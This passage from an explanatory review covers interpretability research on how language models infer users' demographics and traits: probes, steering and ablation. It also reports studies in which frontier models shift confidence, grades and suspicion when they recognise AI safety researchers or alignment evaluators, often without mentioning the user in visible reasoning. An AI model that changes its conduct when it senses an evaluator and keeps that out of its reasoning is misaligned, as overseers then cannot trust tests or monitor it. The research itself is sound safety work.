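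Steering one of Llama's beliefs about the user also changed its answers about the other 12 attributes, 37% of the time on average. Some of this may be legitimate, since learning that a user is a schoolchild and not a surgeon should also change a guess about the user's income. But these side effects limit what an experimenter can conclude, because an answer that changes after an edit to "income" may have changed because the edit also altered the model's beliefs about the user's education or politics.

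### Users who say who they are and users who don't

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on stated identities. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes still work when users don't state their identity. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" before 100 everyday requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. They then tested these probes, and others trained on natural conversations, on both kinds of text. For natural conversations, they counted a probe's reading as correct if it matched what the model's multiple-choice answers indicated about the user.

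| Model | Trained and tested on statements | Trained on statements, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on statements | Trained and tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The near-perfect scores deserve little weight. The researchers used only four fixed sentences to express each attribute value, and they tested the probes on held-out requests paired with those same sentences. A probe could therefore score 0.99 by recognising sentences it had seen in training. The scores around 0.4 are more informative. Guessing would get 0.34, so a probe that reads stated identity almost perfectly can be nearly useless when a user has only hinted at it.

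Choi and colleagues ran into the same problem. Linear probes trained on their synthetic prompts did worse than the decoder on text in other formats. Still, models must represent stated and inferred traits in partly similar ways, because probes trained on natural conversations did fairly well on explicit statements. A probe that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on stated identities also worked on stereotypically Asian topics in Gemma, but that test used six rounds of consistent cues, which few real users supply.

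The mismatch may explain why different cues to the same group can have different effects on answers, as Weeber and colleagues found. It is also a reason to be careful with negative results. If a probe trained on explicit statements doesn't detect a user's education from a hurried message about a rash, the model may still represent it along a different direction.

### How literal is the "region"?

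The popular account places each user in a region of latent space near similar users. The best evidence for taking this literally comes from experiments on novels. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati and colleagues cut books into short fragments, many starting or ending mid-sentence, and recorded the activation at each fragment's last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, a linear boundary separated fragments of George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from fragments of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* with over 90% accuracy when the fragments were long enough and the layer deep enough. A small neural network identified which of several novels a fragment came from with 75% accuracy.

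Names and settings must help the probes tell novels apart, since some fragments of *Silas Marner* contain the words "Silas Marner". But the overlap between books by one author suggests that the activations also reflect style, because two novels by Jane Austen have different characters. The probes reached their best accuracy with about 16 directions. Shuffling the words in each fragment hardly reduced accuracy, which suggests that the probes rely more on vocabulary than on sentence structure. Probes trained to separate pairs of French novels were about as accurate on the English translations as on the originals, but that accuracy was only 63 to 82%.

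Writing style can put a text in a particular part of latent space. In these experiments, a "part" means one side of a boundary, so two groups of texts can be in different parts and still lie right next to each other. The models were also small, and the passages came from published fiction rather than from users asking for advice.

The user vectors of Holmov and colleagues are closer to what the account needs, and they don't look like separate regions. The mean cosine similarity between a user vector and the average of all the vectors was 0.89 to 0.92, depending on the model. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) At 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees, the component a vector shares with the average accounts for 0.9² = 81% of its squared length, which leaves 19% for whatever distinguishes the user. Two users who differ from the average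 in unrelated ways will still have vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.81.

Holmov and colleagues call the average the default user. Their probes classified it as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned in all three models, but only "well-intentioned" had high confidence (0.98). They think the conversations they used probably shaped this result. More than half came from a collection of attempts to get around safety training, so the average doesn't show how a model represents its user by default in ordinary use.

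The tight clustering may also come partly from a general property of transformers, whose activations tend to point in broadly similar directions whatever the text is about. The researchers didn't subtract the average activation before compressing activations into v, so some of the component that users share could be common to all text. The variation between users is therefore more informative than the cone they share.

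To compare that part across models, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA). It takes the same conversations in two models and measures whether users who resemble each other in one model also resemble each other in the other. Let X be a table with a row for each conversation, containing the first model's user vector minus the average, and let Y be the same for the second model. In its usual linear form,

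CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Subtracting the averages removes the default user from the comparison. The three pairs of models scored 0.73, 0.73 and 0.79, while shuffled data scored 0.01.

They also rotated one model's user vectors into another's space, using conversations where the two models' inferences about the user differed. The second model's probe then recovered the first model's inference 53 to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation. So user representations are arranged in partly the same way in models trained by different companies and institutes.

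Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because all three user vectors had to encode answers to the same 13 questions about the same conversations. Much of it might also reflect one broad contrast, perhaps between ordinary users and those attacking the model. In every model, the directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a conversational manner nearly coincided, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most. If that contrast is the largest difference among users, CKA could be high even if the three models represented teenagers, nurses and economists quite differently.

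These results are better described as users spread around a single default point than as separate groups of similar users. The distance and direction of each user's displacement from that point carry what the model has inferred about them. Neither the cosine nor CKA shows whether similar users also cluster together. Theory predicted the exact shape of the belief states in the small transformers that Shai and colleagues studied, but nobody has a comparable prediction for users.

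### Do these beliefs guide ordinary answers?

Almost every method here involves asking the model about the user, which may create the belief being measured. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was. They found that only requests for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life or an obituary worked acceptably on real conversations, and only for gender in the 8B model. For other attributes, and for the 70B model, every request they tried was too biased to use.

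Multiple-choice questions have their own problems. Holmov and colleagues gave the model no option to say that it couldn't tell. For education, the only choices were school and university, and Llama chose university for 94% of conversations. Changing the wording and the order of the options also affected the answers. On average, only 72 to 78% of a model's answers across these versions matched its most common answer.

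Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related problem about testing whether a model suspects it is being evaluated. A follow-up question lets the model go back over the whole conversation and combine cues that it hadn't combined while answering. The same applies to guesses about the user, since a model might connect a misspelling, a reference to homework and a mention of a bedtime only when asked how old the user is.

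The user vector partly avoids this objection because it comes from the end of the conversation, before any question. It must already contain whatever the student needs to answer. But it might contain only separate clues, since training selects whatever information predicts the later answer, and the student's remaining layers could combine those clues. The vector shows what the model could infer about the user when it starts to reply, which may be more than it has inferred.

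Chen and colleagues have some evidence that it matters which token a probe reads. One set of their probes read the token after "I think the gender of this user is". They trained a second set on the last token of the user's own message, where the model is about to respond to a request. They then steered the model with each set on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered towards two contrasting kinds of user and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the right kind. Guessing would succeed about half the time.

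| Attribute | Reading accuracy, added sentence | Reading accuracy, user's message | Steering success, added sentence | Steering success, user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The probes trained on the added sentence were better at reading each attribute but worse at changing the answers. The difference in steering was about 12 questions out of 120, on one old model and with questions whose answers might well depend on the user, but it went the same way for all four attributes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other probes steered better because their training examples came from a model preparing to carry out many different tasks rather than to name the user's gender. If they are right, the direction that best reveals what a model would say about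 its user differs slightly from the direction that shapes its answers.

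## Does that representation cause the answer to change?

Holmov and colleagues changed models' answers by steering, but an outside intervention can have effects that the model's own activations never have. In the popular account, the model ordinarily infers a user from the cue, and that inferred user shapes the answer. If so, removing the cue's trace from the activations should return the answer to what it would have been without the cue, even though the cue is still in the prompt.

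### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model first reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. The model then reads "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". In a third run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation carries enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

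Activation patching locates only the parts of a model that deal with what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that deal with the language. Two dialogues that differ in a demographic cue usually differ in topic and vocabulary too, so patching between them also locates the parts that deal with those.

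Ablation deletes information instead of replacing it. To ablate a direction v of length 1, researchers change each activation h to

h′ = h − k(h · v)v

When k = 1, this removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. When k is larger, it reverses the component's sign. Suppose the component is 3 when the prompt contains a cue and 1 when it doesn't. Setting k = 1 changes the 3 to 0, and setting k = 5 changes it to −12, but neither restores the neutral value of 1. That value would be restored by patching a single direction, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) defines as replacing that component and leaving everything else unchanged.

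Ablation tests whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour, since an activation can be sufficient without being necessary. A weak result can understate the activation's role, because other parts of a model sometimes take over when researchers disable the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost. Strong interventions can also mislead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting activations push a model outside its normal range, which could make conclusions about causes unreliable.

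### Cues and film recommendations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) applied both methods to cues about the user. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of dialogues, each with five exchanges between a user and an assistant. In the cued version, every user turn contained one cue, such as a cultural reference, a food or a hobby, and all the cues suggested the same identity. The neutral version replaced the cues with neutral remarks and kept the topic of each assistant turn the same. Neither version stated who the user was, and both ended with the same request for five films. The nine identities were Black, Asian, White, male, female, child, adolescent, adult and older adult. The five models tested, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, are all small by current standards.

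The researchers measured changes in the film lists in two ways. The first compares plots by using a separate model to turn each list's plot summaries into a vector. The distance between two lists is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. For the second, GPT-4o labels films that are associated with the cued group, such as *Black Panther* for Black users. The measure is the share of the five films with that label, minus the same share for the neutral list. A human annotator agreed with 93% of a sample of GPT-4o's labels for race, 83% for gender and only 63% for age.

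To measure the change inside the model, they calculated

d = ‖h(cued dialogue) − h(neutral dialogue)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖

where h is the activation at the last token of the request and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They averaged d over the ten layers at which patching the cued activation into the neutral run did most to reproduce the cued run's prediction for the first token of the answer.

The cues significantly changed the recommended films in seven of the nine conditions on each of Llama, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, six on Mistral and four on Qwen3-8B. This test was slightly lenient, because a condition counted if either measure passed the usual 5% threshold, with no correction for the number of tests. Chance alone could produce nearly one positive result per model. Black and child cues changed the recommendations of all five models, while White cues changed none. The models may already answer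 as if the user were White, or the White cues may have been weak.

Dialogues with a larger internal difference also tended to produce a larger change in the films. For Black cues, the correlation between d and the change in associated films ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across models. The highest correlation in the experiment, 0.87, was between d and the change in plots for Asian cues on Llama. For White cues, no correlation with the plots exceeded 0.34. When the researchers asked Llama for books or articles, the correlations were mostly positive but weaker on average.

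These correlations are weak evidence for the account. The experiments always used the model's most probable next token, so any cue that changed the list of films must have changed the activations somewhere. If one user had talked about horses and another about submarines, a bigger difference in activations would probably also have come with a bigger difference in the films, regardless of how the model represented the users.

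But a model's activations can differ without changing its answer. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups equally, although the difference between their activations grew through almost all its layers. When the researchers added a multiple of the average difference back at sensitive middle layers, they reversed nearly all the decisions in some tests. Pushing White applicants' activations towards those of Black applicants turned approvals into denials, while the opposite push had much less effect. So steering can make a representation change answers that it doesn't affect at its normal strength.

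Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found something similar with stated identities. In parts of Mistral-7B, the similarities and differences between demographic groups were much the same as those in the groups' answers to American opinion surveys, with correlations of up to 0.63. But the model made almost no use of this information when predicting survey answers, since replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed its predictions by less than 2% of their error.

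### Two cues at once

Real users give off several cues together, so Yan and colleagues wrote dialogues with two cues to one attribute and two to another, such as race and gender. For comparison, they made versions that kept only one pair of cues and replaced the other with neutral remarks. If v₁ and v₂ are the differences from neutral that each pair produces alone, and v₁₂ is the difference that both produce together, then v₁₂ would equal v₁ + v₂ if the effects simply added. They looked for the weights a and b that brought av₁ + bv₂ as close as possible to v₁₂.

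For race and gender on Llama, the best weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, both fairly close to 1. Across the five models, combining v₁ and v₂ left about 35% of the length of v₁₂ unexplained, while the better of the two alone left about 56%. This is a substantial improvement, although adding a second vector can never make the fit worse.

The model might have been combining particular remarks rather than a race and a gender, since the two-cue dialogue contained the same cues as the single-cue versions. Most of the internal difference seems to have been specific to the dialogue. When the researchers used v₁ and v₂ from a different dialogue with the same two identities, the combination left about 90% unexplained. If the activations had mainly recorded that the user was, say, a Black woman, another dialogue implying a Black woman should have worked much better.

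On the three models for which the researchers report this comparison, film plots changed 28 to 38% less when a dialogue contained two cues than the sum of the changes from each pair of cues alone. Part of this gap may come from the measure. If any rewording of a dialogue replaces a film or two, the sum includes that disturbance twice and the two-cue result includes it only once, so the two-cue change would be smaller than the sum even if the cues had no effect of their own. A list of five films also has limited room for two kinds of content.

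Occasionally one cue changed the effect of another. On Llama, replacing White cues with Black ones raised the share of films associated with any racial group by 26 percentage points when the other cues were female, but by only 10 when they were male. Only 12 of the 405 interactions the researchers tested remained significant after correction, so there is no general rule for how cues interact.

### Removing the signal

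Ablation provides stronger evidence because the prompt stays the same. For each attribute, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences between cued and neutral activations over many dialogues, then removed the component along the other attribute's direction. They ablated the resulting direction in a few layers while the model wrote its list. They tried values of k from 0.5 to 5 on the three smallest models. Targeting each attribute in three pairs gave six cases per model, or 18 in total. They also tried telling the model to ignore the attribute.

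Ablation did at least as well as the instruction on the plot measure in 16 of the 18 cases, and up to 9.2 times better on Qwen3-8B. But in this test the plot measure records how far a list moves from the one the target cue produces alone, and almost any disturbance will move it. The share of films associated with the target attribute is a better measure. The table shows how that share changed, in percentage points, in the seven cases where ablation significantly reduced it and in two where the instruction did better. The "best k" column uses whichever strength reduced the share most, so it is biased in ablation's favor.

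| Model | Cues in the dialogue | Target | Exact deletion (k = 1) | Best k | Instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −1.9 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender and age | Gender | +1.8 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Gender | −0.5 | −3.9 | +5.3 |
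| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Age | −1.1 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Gender | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and age | Age | +2.6 | +1.8 | −7.3 |

The best causal evidence comes from testing race on Qwen3-8B. When the other cues concerned age, exact deletion of the race direction removed about three race-associated films from every ten lists. In a separate run, equally large changes along random directions slightly raised the share of such films. The prompt was the same throughout, so something along the race direction was helping to produce them.

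The largest effect in the table is much less convincing. Ablating gender on Mistral cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points at k = 5, but by only 0.9 at exact deletion. At k = 5, the component along the direction is four times its original size and points the other way, so the intervention may be pushing the model away from gendered films rather than just removing the cue. Exact deletion significantly reduced the target films in only 3 of the 18 cases. The direction may still matter in the other 15, since backup components could have hidden its effect, but these results are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

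The comparison with prompting is just as uneven. On Llama, the instruction reduced the target films by 5 to 8 points in four cases where ablation didn't reduce them at all. On Mistral, it sometimes increased them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested hiring decisions and found a clearer advantage for changing the model's activations. Instructions against bias worked on simple prompts, but after they added a real company's description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B invited Black candidates to interview about 11 percentage points more often than White ones. Moving each activation's race and gender components to the midpoint between the two groups' averages kept the bias below 2.5 points in every test. They chose the midpoint because setting the components to zero had left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

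Neither method reduced general ability much. Yan and colleagues tested their models on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points with exact deletion and 2.8 points at k = 5. Karvonen and Marks found losses of 0.1 to 3.7 points. But exam scores may not reflect damage to the recommendations themselves. At k = 5, the recommendation lists had an overlap score of only 0.39 to 0.59 with the original ones, compared with 0.76 to 0.89 with exact deletion, so the strongest ablation changed many recommendations besides the targeted films.

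Removing one attribute's influence sometimes had little effect on another's, but not always. On Mistral, the ablation that cut gender-associated films by 16.9 points changed race-associated films by only 0.4. On Qwen3-8B, the ablation that cut race-associated films by 13.0 points also cut age-associated films by 10.4. Targeting gender on the same model cut age-associated films by 12.8 points and gender-associated films by only 3.0. If these directions represent attributes of a user, they overlap heavily in some models.

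Ablation can also reduce stereotyping without erasing the group from the model's activations. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, divided Gemma-2-9B's activations into features and deleted those that contributed most when the model matched names to races. Their measure of racial stereotyping about professions fell by 34.2%, while accuracy at matching names to races fell by only 2.1%. Deleting features chosen in another way lowered that accuracy by 14.5% and barely reduced the stereotyping. The equivalent deletion for gender reduced stereotyping by only 6.1% but slightly improved name matching. Qwen3-8B may therefore still represent the user's race after an ablation that makes it recommend fewer race-associated films. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still detect it.

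### A user or a topic?

Even where ablating the direction changes the answer, the direction might represent a topic rather than the user. A user who mentions playground games could be a child, a parent or a teacher. If the model then recommends children's films, the recommendation may depend on a representation of the user as a child, or only on the subject of childhood. Averaging over dialogues with child cues doesn't separate these possibilities, because the dialogues share both the implied user and the subject. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish the two. A recommendation of *Black Panther* after a mention of Kwanzaa could likewise depend on either the implied user or the subject.

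Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found that the topic of a conversation affected the model's answers more than the user's demographics did. They took real conversations by people who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits, and added an unrelated question about salary, benefits, medicine, law or politics. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between the most distinct groups, the average difference was $342, while individual conversations could change the recommendation by as much as $20,000.

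They also compared pairs of users. With Gemma 3 12B, the average difference in recommended salary was:

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added between $173 and $194 to the difference in recommended salary, while changing the demographic group added between $4 and $25. Most of the difference remained when topic and group were both the same, perhaps because this comparison used only broad topics. In a second set of conversations with much finer topics, a statistical model that included topic, demographics and style accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were its best predictors. Probes predicted the users' demographics poorly, with best scores of around 70% for two equally common groups, compared with about 50% for guessing.

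This is a serious problem for the idea that models infer a user's race or age and answer accordingly, but a smaller one for user models in general. Conversations about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and conversations about job hunting lowered it. A model that inferred the user's wealth or bargaining position would produce the same pattern, and the researchers would record it as an effect of topic. Telling the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user helped only with political questions. That would make sense if most of the effect came from the topic, since the models weren't told to ignore the earlier conversation.

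Some evidence suggests that the representation is more abstract than a topic. Yan and colleagues repeated their ablation with directions taken from dialogues in which users stated their race or gender. Ablating these directions also moved the films' plots away from those the cues had produced, in all nine combinations of model and attributes they tested, though usually less than ablating the directions taken from the cues. A stated identity shares little wording with a cultural reference, so the two must affect some of the same activations. But the word "Black" may itself evoke the films that GPT-4o classifies as associated with Black users. The test also used the plot measure at whichever ablation strength worked best.

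Karvonen and Marks provide a stronger example. They gave models anonymous CVs that mentioned membership of a college's alumni network, and the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Neutralizing their race direction, which they had learned from separate prompts that indicated race through names or explicit statements, removed most of that preference. Names and colleges have no obvious topic in common, so the models had probably inferred race from the college and used it in their decisions. But this inference was about a job candidate described in the prompt, and a model may treat the person writing to it differently.

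## Do current systems treat recognised users differently, and do they say so?

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models while varying the user's identity. The models could identify the user from an e-mail address and a memory file of saved notes, not from writing style.

Many people identify themselves this way without typing their name. The version of Claude Code that the researchers used gives the model the e-mail address of anyone who logs in with an Anthropic account. The address and the memory file contain the user's name and employer but not their writing or beliefs, so a model that reacts to those has to recall them from its training data.

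### 280 users and four tasks

The researchers compiled a list of 280 users in four groups of 70. The table gives an example from each.

| Group | Example | Background in the memory file | E-mail address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent AI figures | Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | MIRI, or his published Gmail address |
| Unknown people in AI | Kyle Joffrion | MIRI | MIRI |
| Famous people outside AI | Christian Klien | Racing driver | Gmail |
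| General population | Kyle Joffrion | Student | Gmail |

Kyle Joffrion is an invented person. Comparing the student version of him with the version employed by MIRI, an AI safety organisation, shows the effect of the employer. The MIRI version and Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, share an employer, so comparing them shows the effect of a recognised name. The results for famous people outside AI show whether fame alone has an effect. When the researchers had users ask Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about them, it recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71% of the famous ones, although its answers sometimes expressed doubt about whether it had the right person.

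Every user then sent the same 100 or so items in each of four tasks:

1. Claude said what it would do in a dilemma, then how confident it was that it would really act that way. In one, a starving stranger asks an AI agent for a food voucher reserved for people on a list.
2. Claude estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question without trying to solve it.
3. Claude graded an exchange between a user and an assistant from 1 to 10.
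4. Claude answered a borderline request, such as how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. Another model, which didn't know who the user was, judged whether the reply refused, whether it gave the user what they had asked for, and whether it showed suspicion.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest. The answers to these tasks should not depend on who is asking.

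Claude's confidence in its stated choices was 1.4 percentage points lower for prominent AI figures than for the general population. Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower. These differences are small, but with so many answers they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude was also more likely to reason before answering prominent AI figures, by 4.0 points when it stated its confidence in the dilemmas and by 10 points on borderline requests. It refused them about as often as anyone else.

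Unknown people with the same employers got smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains part of the effect and a recognised name adds to it. Fame by itself had very little effect. In a run without reasoning, Claude's confidence for famous people outside AI was 0.24 points higher than for the general population.

The researchers chose these tasks because a pilot with a few users had shown an effect on them. They dropped others on which the pilot had shown none, including one in which Claude judged whether a transcript showed a model gaming its reward. Most of the dropped tasks had clear-cut answers that Claude nearly always got right. The results therefore don't show how often a user's identity matters across everything people ask Claude.

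### Small averages and large individual effects

A large effect on one person nearly disappears in an average over 70. If Claude's confidence fell by 5 points for one user and stayed the same for the other 69, the group's average would fall by only 0.07 points. Effects in opposite directions also cancel out.

Averaging over prominent AI figures hides how differently Claude treated Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Emily Bender, a linguist and well-known critic of language models. For Askell, Claude's confidence in its stated choices was 5.0 points lower, and the share of trials in which it reasoned was 25 points higher. Its replies to her borderline requests showed suspicion 7.3 points less often than average and gave her what she asked for 8.1 points more often. For Bender, replies showed suspicion 14 points more often and gave her what she asked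 for 13 points less often.

Claude answered each question only once per user, so random variation alone gives each user's average confidence a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. Lasting differences between ordinary users have a standard deviation of 0.44 points. The combined standard deviation is √(0.45² + 0.44²) = 0.63 points, so Askell's shift of 5.0 points is nearly eight standard deviations. Among prominent AI figures, the lasting differences had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, more than three times as large as among ordinary users.

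Askell's confidence shift, the largest measured, was similar when the researchers repeated the measurement. The repetition matters because the largest of many noisy results is usually an overestimate. Her shift was −5.5 points with an Anthropic address the researchers had constructed and −4.5 with her published address. In a separate run with reasoning turned off, the figures were −5.0 and −4.8.

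Her results for suspicion are less certain. Claude showed suspicion 11 points less often with her published address but only 3.3 points less often with the constructed one. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from random variation. The 7.7-point gap between them is only about twice its own standard deviation of about 3.9 points, so it may be partly chance.

Zhong and colleagues also ranked all 280 users by the average size of their shifts across five measures. Only 23 of the 280 were AI safety researchers, but they took all of the top five places and eight of the top ten. The team had deliberately included many safety researchers, which gave them more chances to rank near the top but can't explain why they took so many of the top places.

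### Other models react to other people

To find out whether this was specific to Claude Sonnet, the researchers ran the dilemmas and the grading on 24 models from six series: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT, Gemini Flash, GLM and DeepSeek. They identified the user in a line of the system prompt, and compared Askell with two invented people, each with an Anthropic email address in one version and a Gmail address in another.

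Of the 24 models, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to the Gmail users, and 16 of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Twenty-one models gave her lower grades when the exchange to be graded was quoted in the request (13 significantly), and 22 did so when it appeared as the model's own earlier reply (12 significantly). No model shifted significantly in the opposite direction, and the shifts weren't consistently larger or smaller in newer versions.

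But this comparison combines Askell's name with her employer. Many of the models also reacted to an Anthropic address with an unknown name, though less strongly and less consistently. The 16 significant results therefore don't show that 16 models recognised her.

The researchers also tested all 280 users on GLM-5.2. Its confidence in its stated choices fell by 1.4 to 1.6 points for prominent AI figures, much as Claude's had. The fall was about half as large when GLM-5.2 was given only an e-mail address, without the name and background. People associated with AI safety again made up eight of the ten users with the largest shifts, but they were mostly different people from those in Claude's top ten. Yudkowsky ranked first and Askell 45th.

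Angel Diaz, an invented user with an address at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ranked second on GLM-5.2 and 37th on Claude. GLM-5.2's training data can't have included anything about this person, so the employer probably caused much of the reaction.

These differences limit what we can conclude from the test of 24 models, which used only one famous person. Some of those models might react much more strongly to someone else. The GLM-5.2 run also used a plain system prompt instead of Claude Code, so the change in ranking may not be entirely due to the model. Zhong and colleagues think it very unlikely that developers intended any of these effects. If the effects are accidents of training, there is little reason to expect them to favour the same individuals in every model.

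### Mentions of the user in the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers and auditors read it for signs of problems. If a model wrote that it was being more cautious because it was talking to an alignment researcher, a reader could spot the effect. Zhong and colleagues used a second model to flag any mention of who the user was in the reasoning. They checked a sample by hand and estimated that 94% of the flagged mentions were real and that the second model missed very few.

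With Askell as the user, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30%. The rate was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models tested, and below 2% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, although those two models' answers still shifted significantly. Newer GLM and DeepSeek models also mentioned the user's identity less often than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

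The fall in mentions may be partly an artefact of how they were measured. The researchers counted a trial without reasoning as one without a mention, so a model that reasons less often will get a lower rate. For example, a model that reasoned in 20% of trials and mentioned the user in 10% of those would score 2%. For commercial models, the researchers could often read only a summary of the reasoning, which might leave out a passing remark about the user. They also ignored anything the model wrote about the user in its answer.

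None of this helps someone who can see only the model's reasoning. The two Claude Sonnet models mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of the 14,066 trials checked from the main experiment (0.84%), far too few to account for the shifts.

The researchers also repeated the dilemmas with Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning turned off. The table shows how much its confidence changed, in percentage points. The last row comes from a related experiment with 32 invented employees of leading AI companies. Their memory files described work such as testing Claude for misaligned behaviour.

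| User | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent AI figures, constructed address | −1.34 | −1.07 | 80% |
| Prominent AI figures, published address | −1.52 | −1.26 | 83% |
| Askell, constructed address | −5.49 | −5.02 | 91% |
| Askell, published address | −4.53 | −4.84 | 107% |
| Invented alignment evaluators | −3.82 | −1.70 | 45% |

Stating that an invented user evaluates alignment had a large effect, but more than half of it disappeared without reasoning. Claude was also much more open about these users than about recognised ones. For some of them, it mentioned the user's identity in 25% of its responses and the possibility of an evaluation in 48%. The effect of recognised names mostly remained without written reasoning. Claude might still use its reasoning to adapt to Askell when reasoning is on, but it can adapt to her almost as much without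 it.

The user's identity may therefore have affected an answer even if the reasoning of these GPT or Claude models doesn't mention the user. A mention doesn't prove that it did, since a model can mention someone's employer without that changing the answer. Reading one conversation more carefully wouldn't help much, because nobody can tell from a single answer that the model's confidence is 1.4 points lower than it would have been for a stranger. The researchers found the shifts only by sending the same questions under many identities and comparing the answers.

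Safety tests often use invented names and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on recognising a real person. Safety researchers who test from their own accounts could instead see behaviour that most users don't, since they are among the users for whom the answers change most.

Clearer grading criteria sometimes reduced the gap between users. Telling Claude to be objective, or that the answer came from GPT or an unnamed model, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Three of the four detailed marking schemes written by other models closed it, but the longest one didn't. Among the published schemes, Prometheus's closed the gap, but MT-Bench's and UltraFeedback's didn't.

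### Five days with a personalised chatbot

Zhong and colleagues measured the model's answers to isolated questions, but didn't test what happens to people who keep talking to a chatbot that knows about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

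The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of a chatbot. The control chatbot kept no information from one day to the next. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, work, politics and recent life events.

The researchers told both personalised chatbots to use this information subtly, without revealing that they had it, and to name in their reasoning the details they were using. A person who saw only the replies would have to notice the personalisation without being told about it. On average people did notice, rating the memory and survey chatbots 0.80 and 0.94 points more personalised than the control on a seven-point scale.

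Personalisation nevertheless had little effect on most of the outcomes the researchers had planned to test. With both the personalised and control versions, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, by about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and described their conversations as increasingly deep or intimate. People with personalised chatbots didn't regret sharing information any more than the control group did, and they accepted no more of the impossible uses for a paperclip that an AI assistant suggested in a test of over-reliance.

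Only one planned comparison between versions was significant after correction. Over five days, people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for personal advice, but the survey group didn't show a similar fall. The survey group's comfort with asking experts, relative to asking the chatbot, was 0.30 points higher than the control group's. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person, but they didn't test this explanation.

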